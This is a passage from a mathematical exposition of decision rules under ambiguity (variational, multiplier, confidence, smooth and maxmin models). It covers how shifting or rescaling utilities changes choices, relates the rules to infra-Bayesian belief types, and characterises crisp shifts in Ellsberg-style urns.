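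The earlier proof of shift-invariance used rescaling to find the value of a doubled profile. The weak axiom makes that step unnecessary. As before, I(φ) is the value of an act with profile φ. Suppose the utility scale is wide enough for the acts we need. Take an act with profile 2φ and a constant worth 2I(φ), and mix each half and half with an outcome worth 0. This gives the profile φ and the constant I(φ), and she is indifferent between them by the definition of I. Now replace the outcome worth 0 with one worth 2b, still half and half. By weak certainty independence she is still indifferent, so

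I(φ + b) = I(φ) + b

Maccheroni and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the weak axiom and Gilboa and Schmeidler's other axioms exactly when a variational rule represents them. In the maxmin proof, the rescaling equation removed the constant term from each linear function that touched I. Without that equation, the constant term stays and becomes the rule's ambiguity cost for the distribution formed by the function's weights.

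*A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* covers the case where people also distort known probabilities, and the same division appears there. Roughly, if adding an unambiguous amount to the options leaves preferences unchanged, the result is a generalised variational rule. If mixing the options with an unambiguous amount leaves preferences unchanged, the result is a generalised maxmin rule.

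### Rescaling utility with and without the cost

Suppose an analyst wants to describe a variational agent's preferences in new units, replacing each utility u by au + b, with a positive. The cost is an amount of utility, so she has to multiply it by a as well:

min over p of [Σ p(s) (a f(s) + b) + a c(p)] = a V(f) + b

The pair (au + b, ac) therefore describes the same preferences as (u, c). In the example, tripling the costs along with the utilities gives totals of 15 + 0, 9 + 3 and 3 + 12. The bet is now worth 12, so she still takes it over the sure option, whose utility has risen from 3.5 to 10.5.

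If the stakes themselves change and the cost stays put, we get

min over p of [a Σ p(s) f(s) + c(p)] = a × min over p of [Σ p(s) f(s) + c(p)/a]

So multiplying utilities by *a* has the same effect on her choices as dividing every ambiguity cost by *a*. Maccheroni and colleagues interpret *u* as the agent's attitude to risk and *c* as her attitude to ambiguity, and for a given *u*, a lower cost means more ambiguity aversion. Tripling *u* alone therefore makes her more ambiguity-averse, even though it looks like a change of units.

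Raising the stakes divides the costs by a larger number, which can't raise the minimum, so the value of an act per unit of stake falls or stays the same. When the alternative is a sure amount, higher stakes can therefore move the agent from the uncertain act to the sure one but never the other way. At very low stakes only the zero-cost distributions matter, and the agent with the urn values a bet on red at half the prize. At very high stakes the costs are negligible, and she values it at little more than a tenth of the prize, as if she followed the maxmin rule with every finite-cost distribution in her prior set. A variational rule with unbounded utility is scale-invariant only if dividing its costs by any positive number leaves them unchanged, which means that every cost is zero or infinite and the rule is maxmin.

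A sensible agent's choices can depend on the scale of utility even though utility has no natural unit, because the stakes at which she changes her mind don't depend on the unit. If we gradually scale up the original choice between (10, 0) and 3.5, she switches when the prize reaches 16. An analyst who uses a unit half the size will report the same prize as 32, and the ambiguity costs as 0, 2 and 8. A figure for an ambiguity cost is therefore meaningless unless we specify the unit of utility.

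### The multiplier rule

The variational rule that economists use most is older than the general theory. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed it in 2001 for macroeconomic models in which people doubt their own forecasts. The agent has a best guess q, the reference distribution, and the cost of any other distribution depends on how far it is from q:

c(p) = θ R(p‖q), where R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)]

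R is the *relative entropy* of p with respect to q, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, Strzalecki (2008) describes the positive parameter θ as the degree of trust in the reference distribution q. If θ is infinite, the decision maker trusts q completely and maximises expected utility.

The minimum has a closed form. For a given act f, define a new distribution that shifts probability towards the bad states:

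p\*(s) = q(s) exp(−f(s)/θ) / Z, where Z = Σ q(s) exp(−f(s)/θ)

Taking logarithms gives log p\*(s) = log q(s) − f(s)/θ − log Z. If we put this into the definition of R(p‖p\*), multiply by θ and rearrange, we find that for every p

Σ p(s) f(s) + θ R(p‖q) = −θ log Z + θ R(p‖p\*)

The left side is what the agent minimises. On the right, only the last term depends on p, and it is smallest, at zero, when p = p\*. Hence

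V(f) = −θ log Σ q(s) exp(−f(s)/θ) = −θ log E[exp(−f/θ)]

with the expectation taken under q.

Suppose the reference distribution is a fair coin, θ is 10, and an act pays 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Then Z = 0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5 = 0.684, and the act is worth −10 × log 0.684 = 3.80, so the agent prefers a sure 4. Dividing all the utilities by ten while keeping θ at 10 changes Z to 0.5 × e^(−0.1) + 0.5 = 0.952 and the act's value to 0.488. The sure option is now worth 0.4, so the agent takes the act.

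| All utilities multiplied by | Act | Value with θ = 10 | Sure option | Probability of heads under p\* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 0) | 0.488 | 0.4 | 0.475 | Act |
| 0.5 | (5, 0) | 2.19 | 2 | 0.378 | Act |
| 1 | (10, 0) | 3.80 | 4 | 0.269 | Sure option |
| 3 | (30, 0) | 6.45 | 12 | 0.047 | Sure option |
| 10 | (100, 0) | 6.93 | 40 | 0.00005 | Sure option |

The value in the third column hardly rises between the last two rows. Z can't fall below 0.5 however large the prize on heads, so the act is never worth more than 10 × log 2, or about 6.93. An agent whose best guess is that the coin is fair would turn down a million units on heads for a sure 7. This is hard to defend as a general attitude to ambiguity, and anyone who picks θ to fit choices at one level of stakes should check what it implies at the highest stakes in the model.

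The formula depends on utility only through the ratio f/θ, apart from the θ in front. Therefore

−θ log E[exp(−af/θ)] = a × [−(θ/a) log E[exp(−f/(θ/a))]]

and multiplying utility by a has the same effect on choice as dividing θ by a. The agent who faces a tenth of the original stakes with θ = 10 behaves like one who faces the original stakes with θ = 100. That agent values (10, 0) at 4.88 and takes it over the sure 4. Strzalecki proves that two descriptions of a multiplier agent's preferences agree exactly when they have the same reference distribution, one utility is a times the other plus a constant, and the first θ is a times the second. He compares this to the adjustment that economists make to a coefficient of absolute risk aversion when they change currency.

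The comparison is a close one. When no act involves a lottery with known odds, minimising over distributions gives the same ranking as maximising the expected value, under q, of

v = −exp(−u/θ)

The agent then behaves like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with utility v. Adding b to u multiplies v by the positive constant exp(−b/θ), which leaves choices unchanged. Multiplying u by a raises exp(−u/θ) to the power a. This changes v nonlinearly and can reverse a choice, just as taking logarithms did for the farmer.

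Because of this equivalence, choices made without known odds may not reveal whether an agent dislikes risk or ambiguity. Strzalecki describes one agent with u(x) = −exp(−x) and infinite θ, who dislikes risk but isn't worried about ambiguity, and another with u(x) = x and θ = 1, who is neutral to risk but worried about ambiguity. The two make identical choices unless they are offered lotteries with known odds, such as a draw from an urn known to be half red. The agent in the table values a known even chance of 10 at 5 and the doubtful coin at 3.80. The difference of 1.20 is an ambiguity premium, and Strzalecki proposes using such premiums to estimate θ. At a tenth of the stakes, the premium is 0.0125, about 1/96 as large.

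Strzalecki found that adding three of Savage's axioms, including the sure-thing principle, to the axioms of the variational rule singles out relative entropy. Maccheroni and colleagues had thought relative entropy was a choice of convenience and doubted that any meaningful axioms would single it out. Under the combined axioms, the agent must maximise the expected value of some function of u. Weak certainty independence and uncertainty aversion together restrict that function to the exponential form, with the linear form as a limiting case. The exponential form, and the relative entropy that goes with it, therefore results partly from requiring that common shifts of utility leave choices unchanged.

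### Utility confined to an interval

If utility is unbounded and we fix its unit, a variational agent's choices determine her cost function uniquely. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues examine the case where utility is bounded above and below. There is then a smallest and a largest cost function that represent her preferences. The two often differ, and any convex function between them that meets the continuity condition also represents her preferences.

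A distribution's cost affects choice only if some act makes that distribution the worst case. Suppose the utilities span an interval of length L. If a distribution costs L or more, then for any act, expected utility plus cost is at least the utility of the act's best outcome, so the distribution never lowers the act's value. Raising its cost further doesn't change any choice.

For example, suppose the maxmin agent's prior set gives red a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and her utilities lie between 0 and 10. Her largest cost function is zero on the prior set and infinite outside it. Her smallest is also zero on the prior set, but outside it equals 10 times the distance to the nearest end, so a red probability of 0.1 has cost 1 and a red probability of 0 has cost 2. For the bet (10, 0), lowering the probability of red from 0.2 to 0 reduces expected utility by 2 and adds 2 in cost, so their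 sum stays the same. For any act with utilities between 0 and 10, moving outside the prior set never lowers the minimum of this sum, so the two cost functions always lead to the same choices.

The largest and smallest cost functions can imply different choices once utilities leave the interval from 0 to 10. Under both, the bet (10, 0) is worth 2, and she takes it over a sure 1.5. If we triple the utilities, the bet becomes (30, 0) and the sure option becomes 4.5. Under the largest cost function, the bet is worth 6, so she still takes it. Under the smallest, she can lower the red share to 0 at a cost of 2, so the bet is worth only 2 and she takes the sure option. Even an analyst who had observed every choice with utilities between 0 and 10 could not tell which she would take. Scaling utilities down avoids this problem because they stay inside the interval.

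Many models confine utility to an interval, for instance when utility is the probability of reaching a goal. For a multiplier agent, the length of the interval then limits how much ambiguity can matter. With a fair-coin reference distribution and θ = 10, if utilities lie between 0 and 10, p\* can give heads any probability from 0.269 to 0.731. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the range narrows to between 0.475 and 0.525. By a theorem of Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, one can discard all distributions outside this range without changing the value of any act, and they interpret the remaining set as the uncertainty that the agent perceives. An analyst who rescales utilities from the longer interval to the shorter one must therefore also reduce θ from 10 to 1, or the model will describe someone who is almost sure the coin is fair.

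### When every model may be wrong

A multiplier agent doubts one reference distribution. A government choosing a climate policy may have several climate models, be unsure which is best, and suspect that all of them are wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a variational rule for this situation. The agent starts with a set Q of models that she has some scientific reason to take seriously, and the cost of any other distribution depends on its distance from the nearest model in Q. With relative entropy as the distance, an act's value is its lowest multiplier value over the set:

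V(f) = min over q in Q of [−θ log Σ q(s) exp(−f(s)/θ)]

This rule separates two kinds of caution, only one of which depends on the scale of utility. Suppose one model gives red a probability of 0.4, another gives it 0.6, and θ is 10. An agent who is unsure which model is right, but certain that one of them is, values the bet (10, 0) at 4 and takes it over a sure 3.5. If she also fears that both are wrong, she values the bet at 2.91 and takes the sure 3.5. At a tenth of the stakes, she values the bet at 0.388 and takes it over a sure 0.35, because her fear that both models are wrong now has almost no effect. She still evaluates the bet using the less favourable model.

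Under this rule, a decision maker who fears misspecification cannot be indifferent to the scale of utility. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues prove that if her choices satisfy certainty independence, she follows the maxmin rule over Q and trusts the models completely, in the sense that distributions outside Q and its mixtures carry an infinite penalty. They conclude that a theory of misspecification has to weaken certainty independence. Someone who considers scale-invariance essential to rational choice could instead treat the result as a reason to enlarge Q until no doubts remain, but this would give far-fetched distributions the same standing as serious models.

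Relative entropy is not responsible for the dependence on scale. The 2025 paper also considers a different distance, the Gini index, which for moderate stakes turns the multiplier rule into a trade-off between mean and variance:

V(f) = mean of f − (variance of f)/(2θ)

For the fair coin with θ = 10, the act (10, 0) has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it is worth 3.75, less than a sure 4. If all utilities are divided by ten, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the act is worth 0.4875, more than a sure 0.4. The choice changes because the mean shrinks by a factor of ten but the variance shrinks by a factor of a hundred.

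The units of the penalty matter again when we compare people. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that if two agents have the same utility function, the one with the lower cost function is more averse to misspecification. The comparison can fail if their utility functions differ. Suppose one analyst reports that Ann has θ = 10 and another reports that Bob has θ = 1, which makes Bob look far more averse to misspecification. If both analysts gave the worst outcome a utility of 0, but the first gave the top prize 10 and the second gave it 1, Ann and Bob may well make exactly the same choices.

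## When does a common shift change the choice?

For some agents, multiplying all utilities by the same positive number never changes their choices, but adding the same amount to every utility may. This is the opposite of how variational agents behave. Two well-known rules can produce this pattern. One divides expected utility by a level of confidence, and the other averages a curved function of expected utility.

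### Dividing by confidence

Chateauneuf and Faro (2008), in *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions*, start from the thought that a person may trust some distributions more than others. The agent gives each distribution p a confidence level κ(p) between 0 and 1, with at least one distribution at 1, and discards any distribution whose level is below a positive threshold t. Some outcome is the worst possible, and its utility is zero, so no utility is negative. The value of an act is

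V(f) = min over p with κ(p) ≥ t of [Σ p(s) f(s)] / κ(p)

Dividing expected utility by a small confidence level κ gives a large number, so a distribution the decision maker has little confidence in determines the value only if expected utility under it is very low. If κ is 1 on a set of priors and 0 outside it, the rule is maxmin.

Suppose an agent has full confidence that an urn is half red and half black. Her confidence falls linearly to 0.5 as the probability of red falls to 0.1 or rises to 0.9, and 0.5 is also her threshold. For the bet (10, 0) on red, the even split gives 5/1 = 5 and the distribution (0.1, 0.9) gives 1/0.5 = 2. No other distribution gives less, so the bet is worth 2 and she takes a sure 3 instead. (A sure amount is worth exactly its utility, because the lowest quotient comes from a distribution with confidence 1.)

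Adding 10 to every utility changes the bet to (20, 10). The even split then gives 15, and (0.1, 0.9) gives 11/0.5 = 22. The bet is now worth 15 and the sure option 13, so she switches to the bet. A shift of just over 1 would have been enough.

Adding b to every utility raises the quotient for p by b/κ(p), which is at least b and at most b/t, so the value of an act rises by an amount within the same bounds. The value of a sure amount rises by exactly b. An upward shift can therefore move her from a sure option to an uncertain one but never the other way. A rescaling multiplies every quotient by the same number, so it leaves her choices unchanged.

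The axioms also treat scaling and shifting separately. In place of certainty independence, Chateauneuf and Faro assume *worst independence*, which says that an agent who is indifferent between two acts stays indifferent when she mixes both with the worst outcome in the same proportion. The worst outcome has utility zero, so the earlier proof of scale-invariance still works. The proof of shift-invariance fails because it needs mixtures with better constants, for which they assume only *bounded attraction for certainty*. This axiom says that there is a fixed number δ ≥ 1 such that, whenever she is indifferent between an act f and a sure outcome x, an even mixture of x and any outcome y is at least as good as an even mixture of f and a diluted y. The diluted y gives y with chance 1/δ and the worst outcome otherwise. The threshold t is 1/δ, and if δ is 1 the agent follows the maxmin rule.

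They motivate the change with an agent who is indifferent between the profile (1, 4) and a sure 2. If she mixes each half and half with a sure 2, she gets (1.5, 3) and a sure 2. Certainty independence requires her to be indifferent again, but they want to allow her to prefer (1.5, 3) because the constant part smooths the uncertain act. The usual reason for liking mixtures is hedging, but a constant can't hedge anything. A better defence is that she can tolerate ambiguity more easily when her worst outcome improves, here from 1 to 1.5.

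### Where is zero?

Confidence levels, unlike ambiguity costs, aren't measured in units of utility, but the rule still needs a fixed zero for utility. Chateauneuf and Faro show that if t is below 1, multiplying the utility function by a positive number leaves choices unchanged, but adding a constant can change them. Utility here has a natural zero, as weight does. An analyst who prefers to give the worst outcome a utility of 10 has to subtract 10 from every utility before dividing by confidence.

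This makes predictions depend on what counts as the worst outcome. Suppose one analyst takes it to be losing the bet, and another takes it to be bankruptcy, which is 10 units worse. If both use the confidence levels in the example, the first evaluates the bet as (10, 0) and the sure option as 3, and predicts the sure option. The second evaluates them as (20, 10) and 13, and predicts the bet. Neither option can lead to bankruptcy or anything close to it, so it is uncomfortable that bankruptcy affects the prediction.

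The rule also fails for negative utilities. With a confidence level of 0.5 on some distribution, a sure loss of 1 would be worth −1/0.5 = −2 instead of −1. For future work, Chateauneuf and Faro suggest choosing a reference outcome, dividing utilities above it by confidence and multiplying utilities below it by confidence. The reference outcome would then be the fixed zero.

Confidence levels also need careful interpretation because different levels can produce the same choices. Raising κ(p) affects choice only once it pushes some act's quotient below the act's current value, so κ(p) can rise to the minimum, over all acts, of [Σ p(s) f(s)] / V(f) without changing any choice. For an agent who maximises expected utility with a fair coin, the bet (10, 0) is worth 5 and has an expected utility of 1 under (0.1, 0.9), so her confidence in that distribution can be as high as 0.2. Chateauneuf and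 Faro (2011), in *On the Confidence Preferences Model*, point out that such an agent need not put all her confidence in one distribution, although slightly more confidence in the others could stop her from maximising expected utility. The agent with the urn has a level of 0.5 where at most 0.2 would be harmless, so she undervalues the bet.

### Averaging a curved function

A maxmin agent's prior set reflects both what she knows and how cautious she is. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, separate them by giving the agent a probability μ(p) that each candidate distribution p is the right one, and an increasing function φ that captures her attitude to not knowing which it is:

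V(f) = Σ μ(p) φ(Σ p(s) f(s)), summed over the candidate distributions

She works out the act's expected utility under each candidate distribution, applies φ to each result and averages. If φ is linear, she maximises expected utility under the average distribution. If φ is concave, she dislikes acts whose expected utility varies between candidates. For example, someone might trust a 20 per cent guess that a particular expert is the best informed less than a 20 per cent chance in a lottery, and so want to be more careful when acting on the guess.

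The model rests on three assumptions. The agent maximises expected utility when the odds are known. She also maximises expected utility, perhaps with a different attitude to risk, when she bets on which distribution is right. She treats any act as a bet on the distributions that pays, for each one, the sure amount the act would be worth if that distribution were right. One objection is that nobody may ever be able to settle which distribution was right, so such bets may be impossible to pay out. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that observable events, such as which expert turns out to be the best informed, can often stand in for the distributions.

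Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains either 80 red balls or 5, the agent thinks the two equally likely, and a bet pays 20 units of utility on red. Its expected utility is 16 or 1. If φ is the square root, the average of φ is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. A sure 6.25 gives the same φ, so the bet is worth 6.25 and she prefers a sure 7. If we multiply every utility by 4, the expected utilities become 64 and 4, and the bet is worth 5² = 25, still less than the sure option's 28. If we instead add 20 to the original utilities, the expected utilities become 36 and 21. The bet is then worth 28.0 and the sure option 27, so she takes the bet.

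The next table gives the sure amount that the bet is worth under four choices of φ.

| φ(x) | Original, against a sure 7 | Add 20, against 27 | Divide by 10, against 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8.5: bet | 28.5: bet | 0.85: bet |
| √x | 6.25: sure option | 28.0: bet | 0.625: sure option |
| −exp(−x/10) | 5.92: sure option | 25.92: sure option | 0.82: bet |
| log(x + 5) | 6.22: sure option | 27.65: bet | 0.80: bet |

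When φ is the exponential φ(x) = −exp(−αx), adding the same constant to all utilities leaves choices unchanged, as under the multiplier rule, because it multiplies every act's average φ by the same positive number. When φ is a power function, multiplying all utilities by the same positive number a leaves choices unchanged, because (ax)^ρ = a^ρ x^ρ. The same is true of the logarithm, because log(ax) is log x plus a constant.

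Conversely, suppose that choices survive every common shift, whatever candidate distributions the agent considers. Then φ(x + b) and φ(x) rank all averages in the same way, and by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

φ(x + b) = A(b) φ(x) + B(b)

If φ is differentiable, then φ′(x + b)/φ′(x) = A(b), which doesn't depend on x. Only a constant or exponential φ′ has this property, so φ is linear or exponential. Klibanoff and colleagues prove the same result without assuming that φ is differentiable. For rescaling, the same argument gives φ′(ax)/φ′(x) = A(a)/a, so φ′ must be a power of x, and φ is a power or the logarithm. Only a constant φ′ meets both conditions, so only a linear φ gives both invariances, and an agent with a linear φ is neutral to ambiguity.

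Klibanoff and colleagues measure ambiguity aversion at a utility level x by −φ″(x)/φ′(x). This coefficient is α everywhere for the exponential, while for the square root it is 1/(2x), which falls from 0.05 at a utility of 10 to about 0.017 at 30. Multiplying the coefficient by x gives a measure of relative aversion, which is always ½ for the square root. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* connects this relative measure with the effect of rescaling.

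The points above apply to substitution. If we instead relabel the agent's utilities by adding 20 to each, φ has to change from √x to √(x − 20). The bet is then worth 26.25 on the new scale, so she still prefers the sure 27.

Ambiguity aversion that changes with utility can also mislead a researcher trying to identify ambiguous events. In an example from Klibanoff and colleagues, φ is the logarithm and an agent chooses between two bets that each pay 1 unit. The first is on an event with a known probability of 0.18, and the second is on an event whose probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. She takes the first, since the second is worth only √(0.1 × 0.3) = 0.173. Now suppose both bets also pay 100 units if a third event happens, with a known probability of one half. This raises the expected utilities by 50, so the first bet is worth 50.18 and the second just under 50.20, and she switches.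 A test proposed by Larry Epstein and Jiankang Zhang classifies the third event as ambiguous because changing its payoff reverses her choice. This is wrong, because the event's probability is known and the reversal comes entirely from her lower ambiguity aversion at higher utilities. With an exponential φ, this misclassification never occurs.

### How the rules overlap

An agent with an exponential φ is also a variational agent. The identity behind the multiplier rule also holds when we replace states with candidate distributions and the reference distribution with μ, so she acts as though an opponent could change the weights on the candidates but faced a penalty proportional to relative entropy. At very high stakes she therefore considers little except the worst candidate. Klibanoff and colleagues show that the smooth model approaches maxmin over the candidate distributions as ambiguity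 aversion grows without limit. Maxmin has both invariances, but it is a limit of smooth rules and no single φ produces it.

The square root, by contrast, is scale-invariant with a fixed zero, like the confidence rule, but it can react more strongly to a shift. If the bet's expected utilities are 16 and 0, the bet is worth 4, and adding 0.01 to every utility raises its value to about 4.21. That increase is about twenty times the shift, and smaller shifts give larger ratios. Under the confidence rule, the ratio cannot exceed 1/t.

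### The same division in infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory from AI alignment research about agents whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. It has its own classification of ambiguity-averse beliefs, which matches the economists' rules closely. A belief, called an *infradistribution*, is a set of triples (λ, p, b), where p is a probability distribution, λ is a weight of zero or more and b is a constant of zero or more. The value of an act is

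h(f) = min over (λ, p, b) of [λ Σ p(s) f(s) + b]

The invariances depend on the *minimal* triples, those whose b can't be any lower without leaving the set.

| Type of infradistribution | Minimal triples | Property | Corresponding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | every b is 0 | h(af) = a h(f) for a ≥ 0 | Confidence rule, with λ = 1/κ(p) |
| C-additive | every λ is 1 | h(f + c) = h(f) + c | Variational rule, with b equal to the ambiguity cost |
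| Crisp | every λ is 1 and every b is 0 | both | Maxmin |

The correspondence for the confidence rule holds only for utilities of zero or more, where that rule applies.

The word "crisp" is easy to misread because infra-Bayesianism and economics use it differently. In infra-Bayesianism, a belief is crisp if it amounts to an ordinary set of probability distributions. In economics, an act is crisp if its expected utility is the same under every distribution in the prior set. An agent whose prior set gives red a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 has a crisp belief in the first sense, but a bet on red is not a crisp act in the second.

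A crisp belief can also stop being crisp when the agent learns something. Suppose she has two hypotheses about an urn that may carry a label. Under the first, the label appears with probability 0.8, and red then has probability 0.1. Under the second, the label appears with probability 0.4, and red then has probability 0.5. She gets nothing if there is no label. Before looking, she values a bet that pays 10 on red at the lower of 0.8 × 1 and 0.4 × 5. When the label appears, the infra-Bayesian update keeps the factors 0.8 and 0.4 and divides both by 0.4, so that a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1. The weights λ are now 2 and 1, which correspond to confidence levels of 0.5 and 1.

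She therefore values the bet at 2 and takes a sure 3, but she reverses her choice if every utility rises by 10, like the agent in the first example. She reverses because the increase is a common shift only after she has seen the label. Before then, it is a state-dependent shift, since an increase of 10 that depends on the label adds 8 to every option's expected utility under the first hypothesis and only 4 under the second.

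## Which shifts that differ between states are harmless?

Ellsberg's urn gives a simpler example of a state-dependent shift that changes choices. Adding a payment of 10 on yellow, written (0, 0, 10) in the order red, blue, yellow, turns the bet on red into a bet on "red or yellow" and the bet on blue into a bet on "blue or yellow". This doesn't change an expected-utility maximiser's preference between the two bets, but it reverses the maxmin agent's.

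### Hedging

The payment on yellow adds 6.67 to the maxmin value of the bet on blue, which it hedges, but adds nothing to that of the bet on red. The payment's own expected value is between 0 and 6.67, depending on how many of the 60 uncertain balls are yellow. An agent who holds the bet on red evaluates the payment as if none were yellow. If she holds the bet on blue, the number of yellow balls doesn't matter, because the rest of the 60 are blue and pay the same amount.

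Ghirardato and colleagues describe the same reversal with mixtures and note that some people may show the opposite one. Such a person prefers blue to red at first but reverses her preference when yellow is added, because she likes to speculate on the ambiguity and the hedge would remove it.

Hedging can change a maxmin value only within limits. Write k for a state-dependent shift and E_p(k) for its expected value under p. For every act f,

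lowest E_p(k) ≤ V(f + k) − V(f) ≤ highest E_p(k)

where p ranges over the prior set. The left side holds because, under every distribution in the set, f is worth at least V(f) and k is worth at least its lowest expected value. For the right side, take the worst-case distribution for f. Under that distribution, f + k is worth at most V(f) plus the highest expected value of k, and V(f + k) can't exceed this.

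The payment on yellow adds 0 to the value of the bet on red and 6.67 to the value of the bet on blue, which are the two ends of the range. A shift can reverse a preference only if the values of the two bets differ by less than the width of the range, and here they differ by 3.33. For the milder agent, who thinks that between 15 and 45 balls are blue, the payment adds 1.67 to the bet on red and 5 to the bet on blue, which is still enough to reverse the preference.

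A large payment in one state can remove the agent's ambiguity aversion. If she receives 10 or more on yellow, an urn with no yellow balls is the worst case for any act with utilities between 0 and 10. She therefore ranks all these acts like an expected-utility maximiser who is sure that the other 60 balls are blue.

### Crisp shifts

Some state-dependent shifts never change a maxmin agent's choice. If k has the same expected value c under every distribution in the prior set C, then

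V(f + k) = min over p in C of [E_p(f) + c] = V(f) + c

Every act gains c, so the ranking stays the same. These are the *crisp shifts*, and a common shift is the simplest example.

Any other shift k changes some choice. Let m be the lowest expected value of k over the prior set and M the highest, with M greater than m. A sure amount can't hedge the shift, so the shift raises its value by only m. The act −k, whose utility in each state is the negative of the shift, is worth −M before the shift and 0 afterwards, because the two cancel in every state. Suppose the agent chooses between −k and a sure amount c that is more than −M but less than −m. Before the shift she takes the sure amount, because −k is worth only −M. Afterwards the sure amount is worth c + m, which is negative, so she takes −k.

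For the payment of 10 on yellow, m is 0 and M is 6.67. Adding 10 to every utility in −k, to avoid negative numbers, gives the bet on "red or blue", (10, 10, 0). This bet is worth 3.33, so she prefers a sure 5. Adding the payment to both options turns the bet into (10, 10, 10), worth 10, and the sure 5 into (5, 5, 15), still worth 5, so she now prefers the bet.

Ghirardato and colleagues prove the same equivalence for every preference that satisfies the maxmin axioms other than uncertainty aversion. They call an act crisp if mixing it in equal proportion into two equally good acts always leaves them equally good, which makes it useless as a hedge. They prove that a crisp act must have the same expected value under every prior in the set. A crisp act must add the same amount to the value of every profile. The smallest and largest amounts that an act can add, over all profiles, are its lowest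 and highest expected values over the prior set, so for a crisp act these must be equal.

For agents who don't always avoid ambiguity, the prior set in this theorem has to be the one their choices reveal. For example, suppose every ball is red or black, and the probability of red lies between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent who gives equal weight to the worst and best cases behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser who gives red a probability of 0.5. Her choices reveal only that one distribution, so every state-dependent shift is harmless.

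In Ellsberg's urn, if the probability of blue is λ, a shift of r on red, b on blue and y on yellow has the expected value

r/3 + λb + (2/3 − λ)y = r/3 + 2y/3 + λ(b − y)

The shift's expected value is the same for every λ exactly when b = y, so any shift that pays the same on blue and yellow is crisp. For instance, a payment of 6 on red adds 2 to the value of each of Ellsberg's four bets, raising their values to 5.33, 2, 8.67 and 5.33.

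A shift can be crisp even if it depends on colours whose probabilities are all unknown. For example, suppose an urn holds 100 balls, with as many red as blue and the rest yellow, but the agent doesn't know how many of each there are. A shift that pays 0 on red, 10 on blue and 5 on yellow has an expected value of 5 whatever the numbers, because replacing two yellow balls with one red and one blue leaves the average payment unchanged. If it pays 0 on red, 5 on blue and 10 on yellow, its expected value can be anything from 2.5 to 10. Whether a shift is crisp therefore depends on its payments as well as the events it depends on. Ghirardato and colleagues make a similar distinction between crisp acts and unambiguous acts, which depend only on events with the same probability under every distribution in the prior set.

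The width of the prior set doesn't affect which shifts are crisp. An agent who is sure that Ellsberg's urn holds between 29 and 31 blue balls has the same crisp shifts as one who allows anything from 0 to 60. What counts is the number of independent directions in which the probabilities can vary. With three colours, an expected-utility maximiser can ignore a shift with three freely chosen amounts. In Ellsberg's urn, where one unknown number fixes the whole distribution, two amounts are free. If the agent knows nothing about any colour, only common shifts are safe. A narrow prior set does limit the damage, however. For the agent with 29 to 31 blue balls, a payment of 10 on yellow adds between 3.22 and 3.44 to any act, so it can reverse only very close choices. (The same condition matters for reward shaping when the starting state is ambiguous.)

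### Crisp shifts under other rules

The proof that crisp shifts are harmless carries over to the variational rule if k has the same expected value under every distribution with a finite ambiguity cost:

min over p of [E_p(f) + c + c(p)] = V(f) + c

Here c(p) is the ambiguity cost and c is the expected value of the shift. If an agent attaches an infinite cost to every distribution that doesn't give red a probability of one third, she can ignore a payment on red, as the maxmin agent can.

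The multiplier rule gives a finite cost to every distribution over the states that the reference distribution q considers possible. For a multiplier agent, therefore, only common shifts are crisp. Other shifts act like a change in her beliefs. Putting f + k into the closed form of the rule gives

V(f + k) = V′(f) + V(k)

where V′ is the same rule with a new reference distribution q′, in which the probability of each state is proportional to q(s) exp(−k(s)/θ). The amount V(k) is the same for every act, so only q′ affects her choices. A payment in one state makes her behave as if that state were less likely.

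With a fair coin and θ = 10, the agent is indifferent between betting 10 on heads and betting 10 on tails, each worth 3.80. If she already stands to receive 10 on heads, the probability of heads under q′ is only 0.269. The bet on heads brings her total to (20, 0), worth 5.66, and the bet on tails brings it to (10, 10), worth 10. She chooses tails as a hedge, although she still thinks the coin is probably fair. An observer who didn't know about the payment would conclude that she expected tails.

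*Rational preferences under ambiguity* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Ghirardato and colleagues, 2011) extends the definition of a crisp act to rules that violate certainty independence. It requires the act to be interchangeable with some sure amount in every mixture, and shows that this again means having the same expected utility under every relevant distribution. A crisp shift then has the same effect as a common shift of equal expected value, and common shifts aren't always harmless. The smooth-rule agent with a square-root φ switched from a sure 7 to the bet when every utility rose by 20. She would also switch if each option came with a fair coin flip for 40 or nothing, because the flip has an expected value of 20 under both of her candidate distributions.

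### When the shift and the acts rank the states alike

A shift that isn't crisp may still be harmless for the options the agent actually faces. Under Choquet expected utility, there is a simple condition for this. The rule uses the same weights for all acts that rank the states in the same order, so within such a group the agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser. If a shift k ranks the states in the same order as f, then

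V(f + k) = V(f) + V(k)

and if this also holds for g, the shift can't change the choice between f and g.

The maxmin rule for Ellsberg's urn is also a Choquet rule, in which the weight of each event is its lowest probability. For an act that does best on red and worst on yellow, the rule multiplies the utilities on red, blue and yellow by 1/3, 0 and 2/3, as if there were no blue balls. A shift that adds 6 on red, 3 on blue and 0 on yellow has an expected value between 2 and 4, depending on the share of blue balls. It raises the value of the act (10, 0, 0) from 3.33 to 5.33 and that of (9, 5, 0) from 3 to 5, so the first is still better. But it raises the value of a bet of 10 on yellow from 0 to 4, and that of a sure 1 only from 1 to 3, so an agent who preferred the sure 1 would now prefer the bet.

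Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2012), in *Ambiguity in the Small and in the Large*, point out that a Choquet agent maximises expected utility near any act with a different utility in every state. Small shifts can therefore be harmless even if they rank the states differently from the acts. For example, after a payment of 2 on yellow, yellow is still the worst colour for both (16, 3, 0) and (15, 8, 0), so the weights don't change and the value of each act rises by 1.33.

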